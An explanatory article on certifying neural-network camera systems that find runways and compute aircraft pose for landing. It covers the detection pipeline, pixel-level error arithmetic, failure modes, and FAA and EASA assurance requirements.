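# Certifying neural-network vision for aircraft landing

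## How a camera and a neural network guide an aircraft to a runway

Vision-based landing guides an aircraft to a runway using images from its own cameras, without radio guidance from the ground. An onboard computer finds the runway in each image, calculates the aircraft's position and attitude relative to it (its pose), and sends the result to the pilots or the autopilot. Most recent designs find the runway with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training fits to example images, so no engineer writes down what a runway looks like. Such a system is hard to approve because aviation authorities require evidence that a landing system's probability of failure is very small, and much of the evidence they are used to comes from tracing software back to written requirements.

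### Automatic landing today

Airliners can already land themselves at many airports, usually by following the Instrument Landing System (ILS), a pair of radio transmitters on the ground. One of them, the localiser, normally stands beyond the far end of the runway, in line with the centreline. It sends two overlapping beams back along the approach, one on each side of the centreline, each with its own tone. A receiver on the aircraft compares the strength of the tones to find the aircraft's angle left or right of the centreline. The glide-slope transmitter, which stands beside the runway near the touchdown point, does the same for the angle above or below a path that normally descends at about 3°. The autopilot steers to bring both angles to zero, and typically at a height of 50 feet it begins to raise the nose to soften the touchdown.

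Satellite navigation can replace the beams. A receiver's raw position is not dependable enough for a landing, so a station at the airport (a ground-based augmentation system, GBAS) or a regional network that transmits through its own satellites (SBAS) broadcasts corrections and warnings. The aircraft compares its corrected position with the stored coordinates of the runway and computes the same two deviations that an ILS receiver would give. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, an automatic landing also needs a certified aircraft, suitable infrastructure, authorised procedures and a trained crew.

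Both methods have limits. The ILS serves airliners only at airports that have its ground equipment (Airbus, 2020). Satellite signals are so faint when they reach an aircraft that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out. Airbus (2026) gives both limits as reasons for its current research, which aims to land aircraft automatically at airports without advanced ground equipment and to land them where satellite navigation is unavailable. Airbus also wants a position source independent of the others. If two independent sources disagree, the crew knows that one of them is wrong.

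Bad weather is a weaker reason to use cameras than it may seem, because fog hides the runway from an ordinary camera at roughly the same distance as from a pilot, while ILS beams pass through it. Euronews (2026) reported that Optimate, an Airbus automation project, aims among other things to help pilots in heavy rain or fog, but it uses radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder that scans its surroundings) as well as cameras.

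Airbus launched ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing) in June 2018 to find out whether image recognition could replace ground signals. The project ended in June 2020 with automatic vision-based landings, after more than 500 flights, about 450 of them to collect video, according to Airbus (2020). DragonFly followed in November 2020 and focused on operational use. In January 2023, Airbus (2023) announced tests of emergency diversion, automatic landing and taxi assistance on an A350-1000. Optimate began in 2023 with an A350 cockpit mounted on an electric truck, and Airbus (2024) planned to finish it with an automated gate-to-gate flight on a real A350. FlightGlobal reported that the team had moved the technology from the truck into the aircraft, and *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reported that the completed project had spent 500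 hours on the tarmac. The Vision Landing Application, which Airbus chose for the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, builds on this work. Its cameras and software identify runway features and use them to calculate the aircraft's position, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Airbus demonstrates AI-powered Vision Landing Application for future flight operations*. Airbus describes the application as research and "far from commercial certification".

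Vision-based landing differs from Emergency Autoland, an approved system on aircraft with Garmin avionics that lands the aircraft when the pilot cannot. Emergency Autoland takes over the pilot's tasks by choosing an airport, talking to air traffic control and flying the approach, while vision-based landing measures where the runway is. AVweb's *HondaJet Elite II Certified With Emergency Autoland* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration has certified Emergency Autoland on that jet, and that its first activation in service came in December 2025, when a King Air B200 landed itself in Colorado after a sudden loss of cabin pressure. AVweb does not list the system's sensors, but it describes nothing that involves finding a runway in images, so the approval is not evidence that an authority has accepted a neural network for that job.

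### From image to pose

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), an open dataset and benchmark for runway detection, describes the design that much of the field uses and credits the company Daedalean with the original version. The design uses two neural networks followed by an ordinary geometric calculation.

The detector receives the whole image and returns a bounding box, given as the position, width and height of a rectangle around the runway. It also gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold (Bougacha and colleagues use 0.5). The software then crops the image to the area around the box. Far from the airport, this removes nearly everything, because a runway 6 km away may occupy about a hundred pixels in an image of a million.

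A keypoint network receives only the cropped image. It locates known points on the runway, typically the four corners, and sometimes the edge lines. It outputs a list of pixel coordinates and, in some designs, an estimate of the error in each.

The software uses these coordinates to calculate the aircraft's pose, which is its position and attitude. In the simplest camera model, a point at distance X to the side and Z ahead appears f × X / Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f, the focal length in pixels, is a property of the lens and sensor. The software takes the runway's true corners from a navigation database and finds the pose from which they would appear at the pixels the network output. Pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for attitude, and the four corners supply eight coordinates. Fewer points are enough when inertial sensors supply attitude and speed. *A vision-based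 control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, by Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues, cites an earlier analysis that puts the minimum in this case at two points on the runway, or its two sidelines.

This last step uses no machine learning, so engineers can check it like any other avionics software, but errors from the earlier steps carry through to it. If the box cuts off the far end of the runway, for example, the keypoint network has to estimate corners that lie outside its crop. The step also depends on an accurate database of runway corners. Bougacha and colleagues found that the open database they started from was usually off by a few metres, and by more where an airport had renewed its markings. A certified system would need a more accurate database.

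To get the pose to the flight controls, Kraïem and colleagues, of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and Airbus, convert the estimated position into the two deviations that an ILS receiver produces and feed those to an existing type of autopilot. This limits what is new, and so what must be proven, to the camera's side of the interface. The alternative is to steer directly from the image, keeping the runway centred and symmetrical, without computing a pose. They argue against this for airliners because it would need an entirely new guidance law and a new certification effort.

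### What the networks compute, and how they learn

A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes the image with filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3. The program slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products. If the weights are negative on the left and positive on the right, the sum is large where dark ground meets a bright painted line to its right, and near zero over plain grass. The sums form a new grid that maps vertical edges. Each layer of the network applies many filters and typically sets negative results to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the resulting maps. After dozens of layers, the values can respond to whole arrangements, such as two converging lines with a row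 of white bars across the near end.

Filters are an old technique. Kraïem and colleagues find the runway without a neural network, and their image processing begins with the Sobel filter, an edge filter whose few whole-number weights come from a textbook. An engineer can explain why each weight has its value. A convolutional network may have millions of weights, and training sets them all.

Training starts from random weights or from those of a network trained on another task. The program runs the network on a batch of images with known correct answers, called labels, and a formula called the loss reduces the difference between the outputs and the labels to a single number. The program uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and moves on to the next batch. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing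 in the procedure is specific to runways, so the network learns whatever patterns in the images lower the loss. These can include accidents of the dataset, such as a shade of grass or the way one simulator draws asphalt.

A low loss on the training images therefore proves little, since the network may have fitted their peculiarities (overfitting). Developers keep other images apart for two separate purposes. On validation images they compare versions of the network and decide, for instance, when to stop training or where to put the confidence threshold. Because they choose the version that does best on those images, its score there flatters it. Test images serve for one final measurement and should influence no choice at all. ("Validation" has another meaning in aviation, where it is the check that a system's requirements are the right ones.)

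If developers divided LARD 2.0 at random into training and test sets, pictures of the same runway would end up in both, because each runway appears in up to 30 pictures per image source. A network could then score well by recognising places it had seen in training. Bougacha and colleagues instead divide the images by airport. They use about half the airports for training, with any validation images taken from that half, and reserve the rest for the test. A good test score then shows at least that the network can find runways it has not seen before, but not that it can handle conditions absent from both halves.

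### What one pixel is worth

The image settings of LARD 2.0 show how little there is to measure at the start of an approach. Its images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a horizontal angle of 60°. Half the width divided by the tangent of half the angle gives the focal length, 512 / tan 30°, or about 887 pixels. The dataset covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold. At 6,000 m, a runway 45 m wide measures

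887 × 45 / 6,000 ≈ 6.7 pixels.

Suppose the software inferred distance from this width alone, using distance = 887 × 45 / width. If the network placed the corners one pixel too far apart, the measured width would be 7.7 pixels and the estimated distance about 5,200 m, which is 0.8 km too short. If it placed them one pixel too close together, the estimate would be about 7,060 m, which is 1.1 km too long. The error grows with the square of the distance. At 280 m, the same runway is 142 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by only about 2 m.

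A pixel is only a convenient unit here, since networks report fractions of pixels and their errors can be smaller than one pixel or much larger. A higher-resolution sensor or a narrower lens would improve accuracy in proportion, but the camera has to keep the runway in view when the nose points away from it in a crosswind. The approach cone of LARD 2.0 (the range of positions and attitudes it allows) includes attitudes in which the nose points up to 24° to either side of the runway's direction, close to the 30° at which the image ends.

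Using the far corners of the runway as well makes the position estimate considerably more accurate. In an example with a level runway 3,000 m long, the aircraft is on a 3° path and its inertial sensors supply its attitude. At 6,000 m, the far end appears about 16 pixels higher in the image than the near end. The heights of the two ends give a second estimate of distance, but it is still crude, because a one-pixel error changes it by roughly 350 to 600 m. The sideways measurement is far more accurate. When the aircraft is off the centreline, the far end of the runway shifts sideways relative to the near end, and one pixel of shift corresponds to about 20 m of offset at 6,000 m and 1.5 m at 1,000 m. The 20 m offset is an angle of 0.2°, within an approach cone that extends 3° to each side. An autopilot that follows ILS-style deviations needs these angles much more than it needs the distance,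 which is the least accurate of the measurements.

The coarseness also affects scores. Researchers rate a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. At 6,000 m, a box of the right size but one pixel too far to the side has an IoU of about 0.74; at 280 m, the same error gives 0.99. The usual summary score, mean average precision (mAP), counts a detection as correct above a chosen IoU and combines missed and false detections over all confidence thresholds. With an IoU cut-off of 0.5, both boxes count as correct, although they correspond to very different errors in position.

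Time supplies the rest. A camera delivers many images a second, and between two of them the inertial sensors register how the aircraft has moved. A Kalman filter combines the two sources. It predicts the next pose from the last one and the measured motion, predicts what the camera ought to see from there, and corrects itself by a fraction of the discrepancy:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − predicted measurement).

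For a single quantity, the gain K is P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. A noisy measurement has a large R, so it changes the estimate little. If errors are independent from one image to the next, averaging over 25 images reduces the typical error to a fifth. A well-designed filter also rejects outliers and continues to estimate the quantity when a few images are missing.

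Kraïem and colleagues tested such a filter, fed by their non-learned image processing, on a simulated Boeing 747 landing at Toulouse. In clear midday light, the lateral error averaged zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m. The vertical error averaged 0.8 m, with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. The filter cannot remove a mean error like this, because averaging does not reduce an error that every image shares. In darker scenes, the lateral error approached 2 m while the aircraft was still far from the runway.

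### How the pipeline fails

The failures differ mainly in whether anything on board notices them.

The detector may find no runway because of gl, snow over the markings, or a runway unlike those in its training images. The filter can bridge a short gap, but after that guidance stops. Unless another source takes over, the crew flies a missed approach, which means they climb away, then try again or divert. Such losses reduce continuity, the probability that guidance lasts through the approach once it has begun. Losing guidance is usually benign, but less so close to the ground or for an aircraft that has already diverted to its last usable airport. In the simulations of Kraïem and colleagues, the system switched to other measurements when it lost the runway, but these were the simulator's own true values, which no real aircraft has.

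Finding the wrong surface is worse, because it produces wrong guidance without a warning, which is a failure of integrity. The detector may draw its box around a taxiway, a straight road or the parallel runway. The keypoint network then locates the corners of the wrong object accurately, and the geometry produces a clean pose. Opportunities for this error are common, since airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. An independent position estimate, even a rough one, would catch most such errors, because at 6,000 m a parallel runway 300 m to the side appears 44 pixels away from the right one. Kraïem and colleagues therefore start their runway tracker from one satellite fix before they switch satellite navigation off. But developers want vision partly for landing under jamming, and an aircraft that is jammed before it has the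 runway in view has to rely on whatever position estimate its inertial sensors have preserved.

Misplaced corners can lead to a missed approach or to undetected wrong guidance. If the errors are scattered, no pose fits all four corners, the mismatch shows up in the geometry step or the filter, and rejection leads to a missed approach. If the corners shift together, a wrong pose can fit them well. Suppose a network marked the outer edges of paved shoulders, 7.5 m wide on each side, as the edges of a 45 m runway. The marked width would be 60 m, and a distance estimate based on width alone would place an aircraft 6,000 m away at only 4,500 m. The same error would occur in every image, so the filter would not average it out, and the guidance would be wrong without any sign of a fault.

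Lastly, the network may underestimate its own error. In designs where the network predicts the error in its corner positions, the filter uses that prediction to set R, and a monitor may use it to decide whether to accept the measurement. Suppose the filter's position prediction has a standard deviation of 10 m and the camera measurement is 40 m off. If the network predicts an uncertainty of 10 m, K is 0.5 and the estimate moves 20 m in the wrong direction. If it predicts 2 m, K is 0.96 and the estimate moves 38 m. Overestimating the error causes needless missed approaches, while underestimating it allows a misplaced corner that the filter or the monitor might have caught to produce wrong guidance.

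## What airworthiness authorities require of such a system

An airworthiness authority must approve a landing system before the manufacturer can put it into service. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Neither has a rule written for networks that find runways, so both start from the general rules for aircraft systems. Under those rules, the more severe a failure would be, the rarer it must be, and developers must look for their own mistakes and correct them. Developers can comply in the ordinary way for most of a vision-based system, but they have trouble applying the rules to mistakes that training may have left in the network's weights.

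### How often a system may fail

For large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 of the US regulations requires that a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from the FAA's advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B*, which gives guidance on complying with the regulation, not from the regulation itself. The circular assigns a probability to each class of failure condition. The class also determines the development assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour with which engineers must develop a component that could cause the failure.

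| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, significantly more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
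| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulate 75 million flight hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences of one catastrophic failure condition across that fleet is 0.075, so it will probably never happen. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number for a hazardous one is 7.5. The FAA treats such figures as aids to judgement. A calculated probability within the limit is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough, and for the two most severe classes, a result up to three times the limit may still pass.

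FAA guidance defines the hourly figure as the number of occurrences predicted over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. A landing system guides the aircraft only in the last minutes, but the calculation averages its failures over the whole flight. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing if the mean flight lasts two and a half hours, and 10⁻⁸ if it lasts ten.

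The ban on catastrophic single failures may be harder to meet with a neural network than the numerical limit on failure probability. Manufacturers usually compensate for unreliable equipment by installing several copies, but the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Three computers running the same network on nearly the same image will probably misread the same snow-covered markings at the same moment. The FAA makes an exception when the conditions that make a failure catastrophic are themselves extremely remote, but snow, low sun and worn markings are much too common to qualify.

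### Figures for landing guidance

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for landing aids in Annex 10 to its founding convention, and states copy them into national rules. The standards depend on the approach category, which determines how low the crew may descend before they must see the runway or climb away. That height is at least 60 m in Category I and can be as low as 30 m in Category II. Category III allows less, down to an automatic touchdown that the crew may barely see. CAAP (2023), the Philippine aviation authority, requires at least "Level 3" integrity and continuity from the instrument landing system (ILS) transmitters used for Categories II and III.

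For landing in the lowest visibility, ICAO has long set the probability that the localiser radiates hazardous guidance in any one landing at below 0.5 × 10⁻⁹, with the same limit for the glide-slope transmitter. The probability that either shuts down in the critical final stages should be below 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the limit on losing guidance is 4,000 times looser than the limit on wrong guidance. Both limits apply per landing, so unlike the hourly average, they do not relax when flights get longer. They also apply to equipment on the ground, and without that equipment the aircraft alone must produce correct guidance.

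The rules for satellite navigation are a closer model for a camera than those for the ILS, because a satellite receiver also computes a position whose error changes from one approach to the next. Guidance in an attachment to ICAO's *Annex 10* defines an alert limit, the largest position error that is safe for the operation, and the system must warn the crew before the error exceeds it. For flight up to and including approaches without vertical guidance, the assumed rate of integrity failure is at most one in 10⁵ hours. For precision approaches, the integrity requirement applies to any one landing.

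The vertical alert limit for a precision approach lies between 10 m and 35 m. For systems with a limit above 10 m, ICAO suggests some acceptable criteria. When there is no fault, the vertical error should stay below 4 m in 95% of cases and exceed 10 m with a probability below 10⁻⁷ at each location. When there is a fault in the satellites or the correction system, the probability of an error above 15 m should be below 10⁻⁵. Designers calculate this last probability by multiplying the probability of the fault by the probability that the monitor misses it. If a fault occurs in one approach in 10,000, the monitor can miss at most one in ten such faults.

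Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a system meets such limits. A vision system's large errors come mostly from a different kind of mistake, such as drawing a box around the wrong runway, and the spread of its ordinary errors contains no information about how often those mistakes happen. In the simulated landings at Toulouse, for example, if the vertical errors in clear midday light followed a bell curve, an error of 10 m would be 13 standard deviations away and would practically never occur, but that estimate leaves out such mistakes.

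The phrase "any one landing" affects how rare conditions are assessed. Suppose the sun sits directly behind the runway in one landing in a million, and a network gives dangerous guidance in one in 1,000 of those landings. The probability of dangerous guidance is 10⁻⁹ averaged over all landings, but 10⁻³ for an aircraft flying toward the sun. Under ICAO guidance, a crew should not fly an approach whose specific risk is known to exceed the requirement. An applicant therefore cannot rely on the rarity of a condition if the system or the crew could have recognised it in time.

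Europe and the United States both have criteria for landing aircraft in low visibility. Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration*, applicants for Category III combine flight tests with analysis and simulation, and fly enough landings in representative conditions to cover the parameters that affect the aircraft's behaviour. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) adds that if the autopilot disengages below the decision height, the pilot should be able to climb away safely from any point down to touchdown without exceptional skill.

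Little of this transfers directly to a camera. The FAA's *AC 20-191*, which describes an acceptable way to obtain approval for Category II and III landings, tailors its approach and landing criteria to ILS and GBAS. EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* warns that a demonstration with one means of navigation may not hold for another, because the normal errors and faults differ. Engineers have standard models of both for a radio beam, but for a camera they would first have to identify the normal errors and faults.

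### From severity to assurance level

The severity of wrong guidance depends on what the crew can still see and do. ICAO's analysis of satellite approaches assumes that pilots see the runway at a height of about 60 m and correct the remaining error by hand. Even then, a vertical error above 15 m can add a lot to the crew's workload and tempt them to land with an unusually high rate of descent. ICAO classes this as a major event, which corresponds to DAL C. In an automatic landing in fog, nobody sees the error, and the same 15 m could be fatal. A network might therefore need only DAL C as an aid to pilots in moderate visibility, but DAL A as the sole guidance for an automatic touchdown.

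The appropriate DAL also depends on the type of aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, suggests that DAL D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could cause loss of control.

Designers can sometimes reduce the DAL a component needs by adding an independent one that catches its errors. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer caution that EASA allows no reduction merely because the network is part of a larger system. The three, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, found the FAA equally strict. A conventional monitor might therefore lower the DAL of the network it checks, but the applicant would have to show that the monitor is independent and works.

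### How conventional software earns confidence

A DAL sets how rigorously software must be developed, but it doesn't measure how often the software fails. Engineers can measure how quickly pumps wear out, but a programming mistake is present in every copy of the software from the day of delivery and takes effect whenever certain inputs occur. Developers used to find mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA still accepts this for simple systems. Complex systems have too many possible states to test this way, so for these the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences.

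Two industry standards describe most of this process. ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers write requirements for the aircraft, derive each system's requirements from those, and derive each hardware or software item's requirements from the system's. At every step they check that the lower requirements are correct and together satisfy the higher ones. DO-178C covers the software items. Developers refine each item's requirements until a programmer can write code from them, and they record which requirement each piece of code serves. They also write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise, which is called structural coverage.

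For example, the software might be required to begin raising the nose when the radio altimeter is working and shows less than 50 feet. The code for this is one condition with two parts. At DAL C, the tests must execute every statement, which takes one test with both parts true. At DAL B, the condition must also be false in at least one test. At DAL A, the tests must also show that each part can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: both parts true, only the altimeter check false, and only the height check false.

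Measuring test coverage is largely a way to find unintended functions. It does not prove the code correct, because a line can run once and still be wrong. But if tests written from the requirements never reach some part of the code, a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. Coverage works for this purpose because programmers put different behaviour in different parts of the code.

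### Where the method breaks for learned weights

Industry recognised early that a neural network does not fit this scheme. In 2019, SAE International, which publishes ARP4754, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, set up a joint committee. The committee first produced a statement of concerns. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional development assurance alone was not enough.

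The difficulty starts with the requirements. Developers can write one for the whole network, for example that it must place each runway corner within two pixels of its true position. They cannot refine this into more detailed requirements because nobody can define a runway in terms of pixel values, which is why they use a network. According to the FAA, the trained network replaces the lower-level requirements, but the designer can neither derive the network from the higher-level requirement nor show by reasoning that the network satisfies it.

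Tracing fails for the same reason. An engineer can link the code that does the arithmetic to a description of the network and check that the code is correct, but cannot link an individual weight to a requirement about runway corners. The network spreads what it has learned about corners across many weights and uses each of them for other things as well.

Structural coverage can still be measured, but it reveals little about a neural network. The code for each layer is a short arithmetic loop, and one image runs every line, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A network that relies on the shade of the grass beside the runway runs the same lines as one that relies on the painted edges. The two differ in their weights, which the search for unintended functions does not examine.

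In a failure modes and effects analysis, safety engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences through the aircraft. The FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour may not be identified and may not even be identifiable. An engineer can list a failure that someone has thought of, such as the detector drawing a box around the wrong runway, but inspecting the weights would not show that the list is complete or which images would trigger each failure.

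Moving the network from one computer to another adds a smaller difficulty. Developers train it on powerful machines, often in programming languages unsuited to avionics, then convert it to run on the aircraft's more limited computer. The conversion often rounds the weights, which can shift the predicted corners slightly, and far from the runway even a fraction of a pixel matters. Unlike the other difficulties, this one needs only ordinary engineering, since developers can run both versions on the same images and compare the results.

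Wrong predictions also blur the traditional safety case's distinction between random failures and programming mistakes. Engineers can estimate how often they happen, as with random failures, but the same image will always produce the same error in every aircraft with the same software, as with a programming mistake. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the committee's draft standard to the FAA, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also describes safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds with an accepted level of error. These views are compatible if the requirement itself includes an error rate. "Correct" is then a statistical claim about future landings, and the strength of the evidence for it depends on how closely the test images match those landings.

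### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In 2020, the European regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean published a joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. EASA describes it as the first major step in defining "learning assurance", the planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model meets its requirements. EASA and Daedalean worked through one example, which EASA's later guidance lists as a visual landing guidance system.

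Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side descends from requirements to code, and the right side rises through tests to the complete system. The joint report adds a second V for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. For a runway network, the work goes roughly as follows.

The team starts from the requirements the aircraft's designers have set for the learned component and describes its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work. It then collects images that cover those conditions, labels them, checks the labels and divides the images into training, validation and test sets. Before training begins, it chooses the type of network, the loss and the scores it will use to judge the result. It trains candidate networks, selects one and tests it. At this point, the middle peak of the W, the team has a trained model that it has verified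 on a development computer.

The team then converts the model for the aircraft's computer, and engineers develop the surrounding software under DO-178C and the hardware under DO-254. The team verifies the converted model on that computer, integrates it with the rest of the system, and checks the result against the original requirements. It also checks that the data and the learning process followed the plans. If any step fails, the team returns to an earlier one. For example, if the model misses runways in haze, the team may need to add hazy images, use another kind of network or exclude haze from the ODD.

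The process restores traceability in a different form. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe records that cover everything from raw data to the delivered model, so an auditor can find which images and settings produced a given version. These records help explain how a network failed, but they do not link particular weights to particular requirements. A team could also follow every step and still deliver a network that fails in a condition nobody thought to include.

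### What EASA asks of a runway network

EASA's *Concept Paper Issue 02*, published in March 2024, turns learning assurance into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues go through the main ones.

The operational design domain (ODD) has to be precise because the developers judge the data and the tests against it. "Daylight approaches to paved runways" would be too loose, since it does not specify whether dusk counts or how much snow may lie on the pavement. A narrow ODD is easier to cover with data, but the aircraft or its procedures then have to keep the system from being used outside it. Crews already get visibility reports from the airport, but they have nothing comparable for the sun's reflection on a wet runway.

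The data objectives (DM-07 and DM-08) require developers to define their data quality requirements and verify that the data meets them. The images must be complete, accurate and correctly labeled, and must suit the intended domain without critical gaps or biases. EASA's MLEAP research project studies practical ways to check this, among other subjects. Labels need particular care in a landing system, because a systematic mistake, such as marking the outer edge of the shoulder as the runway edge, would affect both the network and the tests meant to catch it.

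Developers also have to choose suitable performance measures (LM-02) and use them to test the model on independent data that reflects operating conditions (LM-05). For landing, a single mAP score would be a weak choice because it gives little information about position errors. Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform on unseen images than on those used to develop it.

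Robustness covers both small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and adverse or abnormal situations, such as dirt on the lens or an unlit runway at dusk. An engineer can test the effect of noise by adding it to every image in a test set and counting how many predictions change. Testing adverse or abnormal situations requires images of them, or convincing imitations.

EASA distinguishes the explanations that developers and auditors need from those that pilots need. Developers may use heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A heatmap that highlights the grass rather than the runway edges can reveal that the model relies on the wrong features, but only on images that someone checks. Pilots need timely information that they can act on. For example, a display might draw the predicted runway outline over the camera image, though this would help them little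 in fog. Where full insight into the model isn't possible, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. It also wants the system to record data in operation for monitoring and accident investigations.

Two further objectives cover tools. Developers must identify the training environment, and they must also qualify it if they want credit for the claim that it reliably produces safe models (LM-03). They must document each conversion of the model from its training version to its aircraft version and show that the conversion does not degrade the model's behaviour (LM-06). If they later change the computer, they must analyse which demonstrations to repeat. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed model installed on the aircraft.

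### What binds in Europe, and what is still a draft

None of these objectives is law. EASA states in *Issue 02* that the paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. But the paper can affect an individual project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, the document EASA and an applicant use to settle a question that existing rules do not answer.

*Issue 02* covers machine learning at EASA's AI Levels 1 and 2. A Level 1 system assists a human, while a Level 2 system works with a human and may take decisions or actions under the human's oversight. EASA left Level 3, advanced automation with little or no human intervention, for later. By these definitions, a camera system that shows the pilots their position would probably be at Level 1, one that steers the autopilot under their supervision at Level 2, and one that lands an aircraft without human supervision at Level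 3.

These AI levels are separate from DALs. A Level 1 display could need DAL A if pilots depended on it close to the ground. Besides limiting the AI level, EASA has said that it will at first accept only applications whose learned component contains no items at DAL A or B and is trained before delivery by supervised learning (training on labelled data). Runway networks are usually trained this way, so the training condition is no obstacle. The DAL limit is more restrictive because it rules out any network whose errors could be hazardous or catastrophic after allowing for the rest of the system.

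The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, include data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules made under that regulation must take them into account.

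EASA published its first proposal for doing so, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes new detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for the aviation domains named in Article 108, which include airworthiness, in a form that other domains could adopt later. The notice differs from the concept paper, *Issue 02*, chiefly in legal purpose, since it drafts text for the regulatory system rather than showing applicants what EASA may expect of them. The notice is a consultation document and creates no obligations yet. EASA intends to add the specifications to the rules of the individual domains through a second proposal.

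EASA also published *Proposed Issue 03* of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. In an overview for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists it as a further step toward consolidating its guidance and preparing future rules. When EASA issued the 2024 version, it planned to follow it within about two years with a document addressing Level 3. The overview does not announce the second proposal or any relaxation of the limit on DALs A and B. In it, EASA describes near-term uses as incremental and insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations.

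### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA plans to work on specific applications first and write general guidance once it has some experience. Its roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Only learned AI, which includes runway networks, is a near-term prospect. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require a system to perform its intended function safely and do not prescribe how engineers build it. It accepts that the guidance supporting those regulations is inadequate, for example on traceability. Applicants agree on the missing methods with the FAA in an issue paper written for their project, preferably starting with functions whose failure would matter little.

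Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing. The pilots can ignore the advice, so the function needed only DAL D. Collins documented the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance.

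The case shows that existing procedures can accommodate a neural network. However, regardless of the DAL, this network is easy to check because it imitates a known algorithm. Engineers can run the original algorithm on any combination of inputs to get the correct answer, and they can generate as many test cases as they like. No algorithm supplies the correct answer for an arbitrary photograph of a runway. The FAA's roadmap lists fast equation solving and perception of surroundings as separate kinds of application to study.

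In meetings with industry, the FAA has also set out six characteristics on which it expects applicants to base requirements. Precision is how closely the output matches the expected output in the modelling data. Expected error is a statistical measure of the error in use. Level of confidence expresses how good a calculated output is. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Data completeness means that the data covers the whole domain of valid inputs. Behaviour includes what the model does inside its ODD, which the FAA calls intended, and what the model does outside it, which the FAA calls unintended.

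Under that division, if the ODD includes wet runways and the network fails when a wet runway reflects a low sun, the failure counts as an error in the intended behaviour. Because this condition is rare, the failure would barely change the average error over all test images. An applicant would have to measure the error separately for that combination, using enough images of it.

The FAA plans to address the most critical systems last. It planned drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo for the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but gave no date for an advisory circular. Harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems "might be possible in three to five years", or between 2027 and 2029, counting from July 2024. The FAA is also studying assurance arguments based on what it calls Overarching Properties, for cases where traditional methods do not fit.

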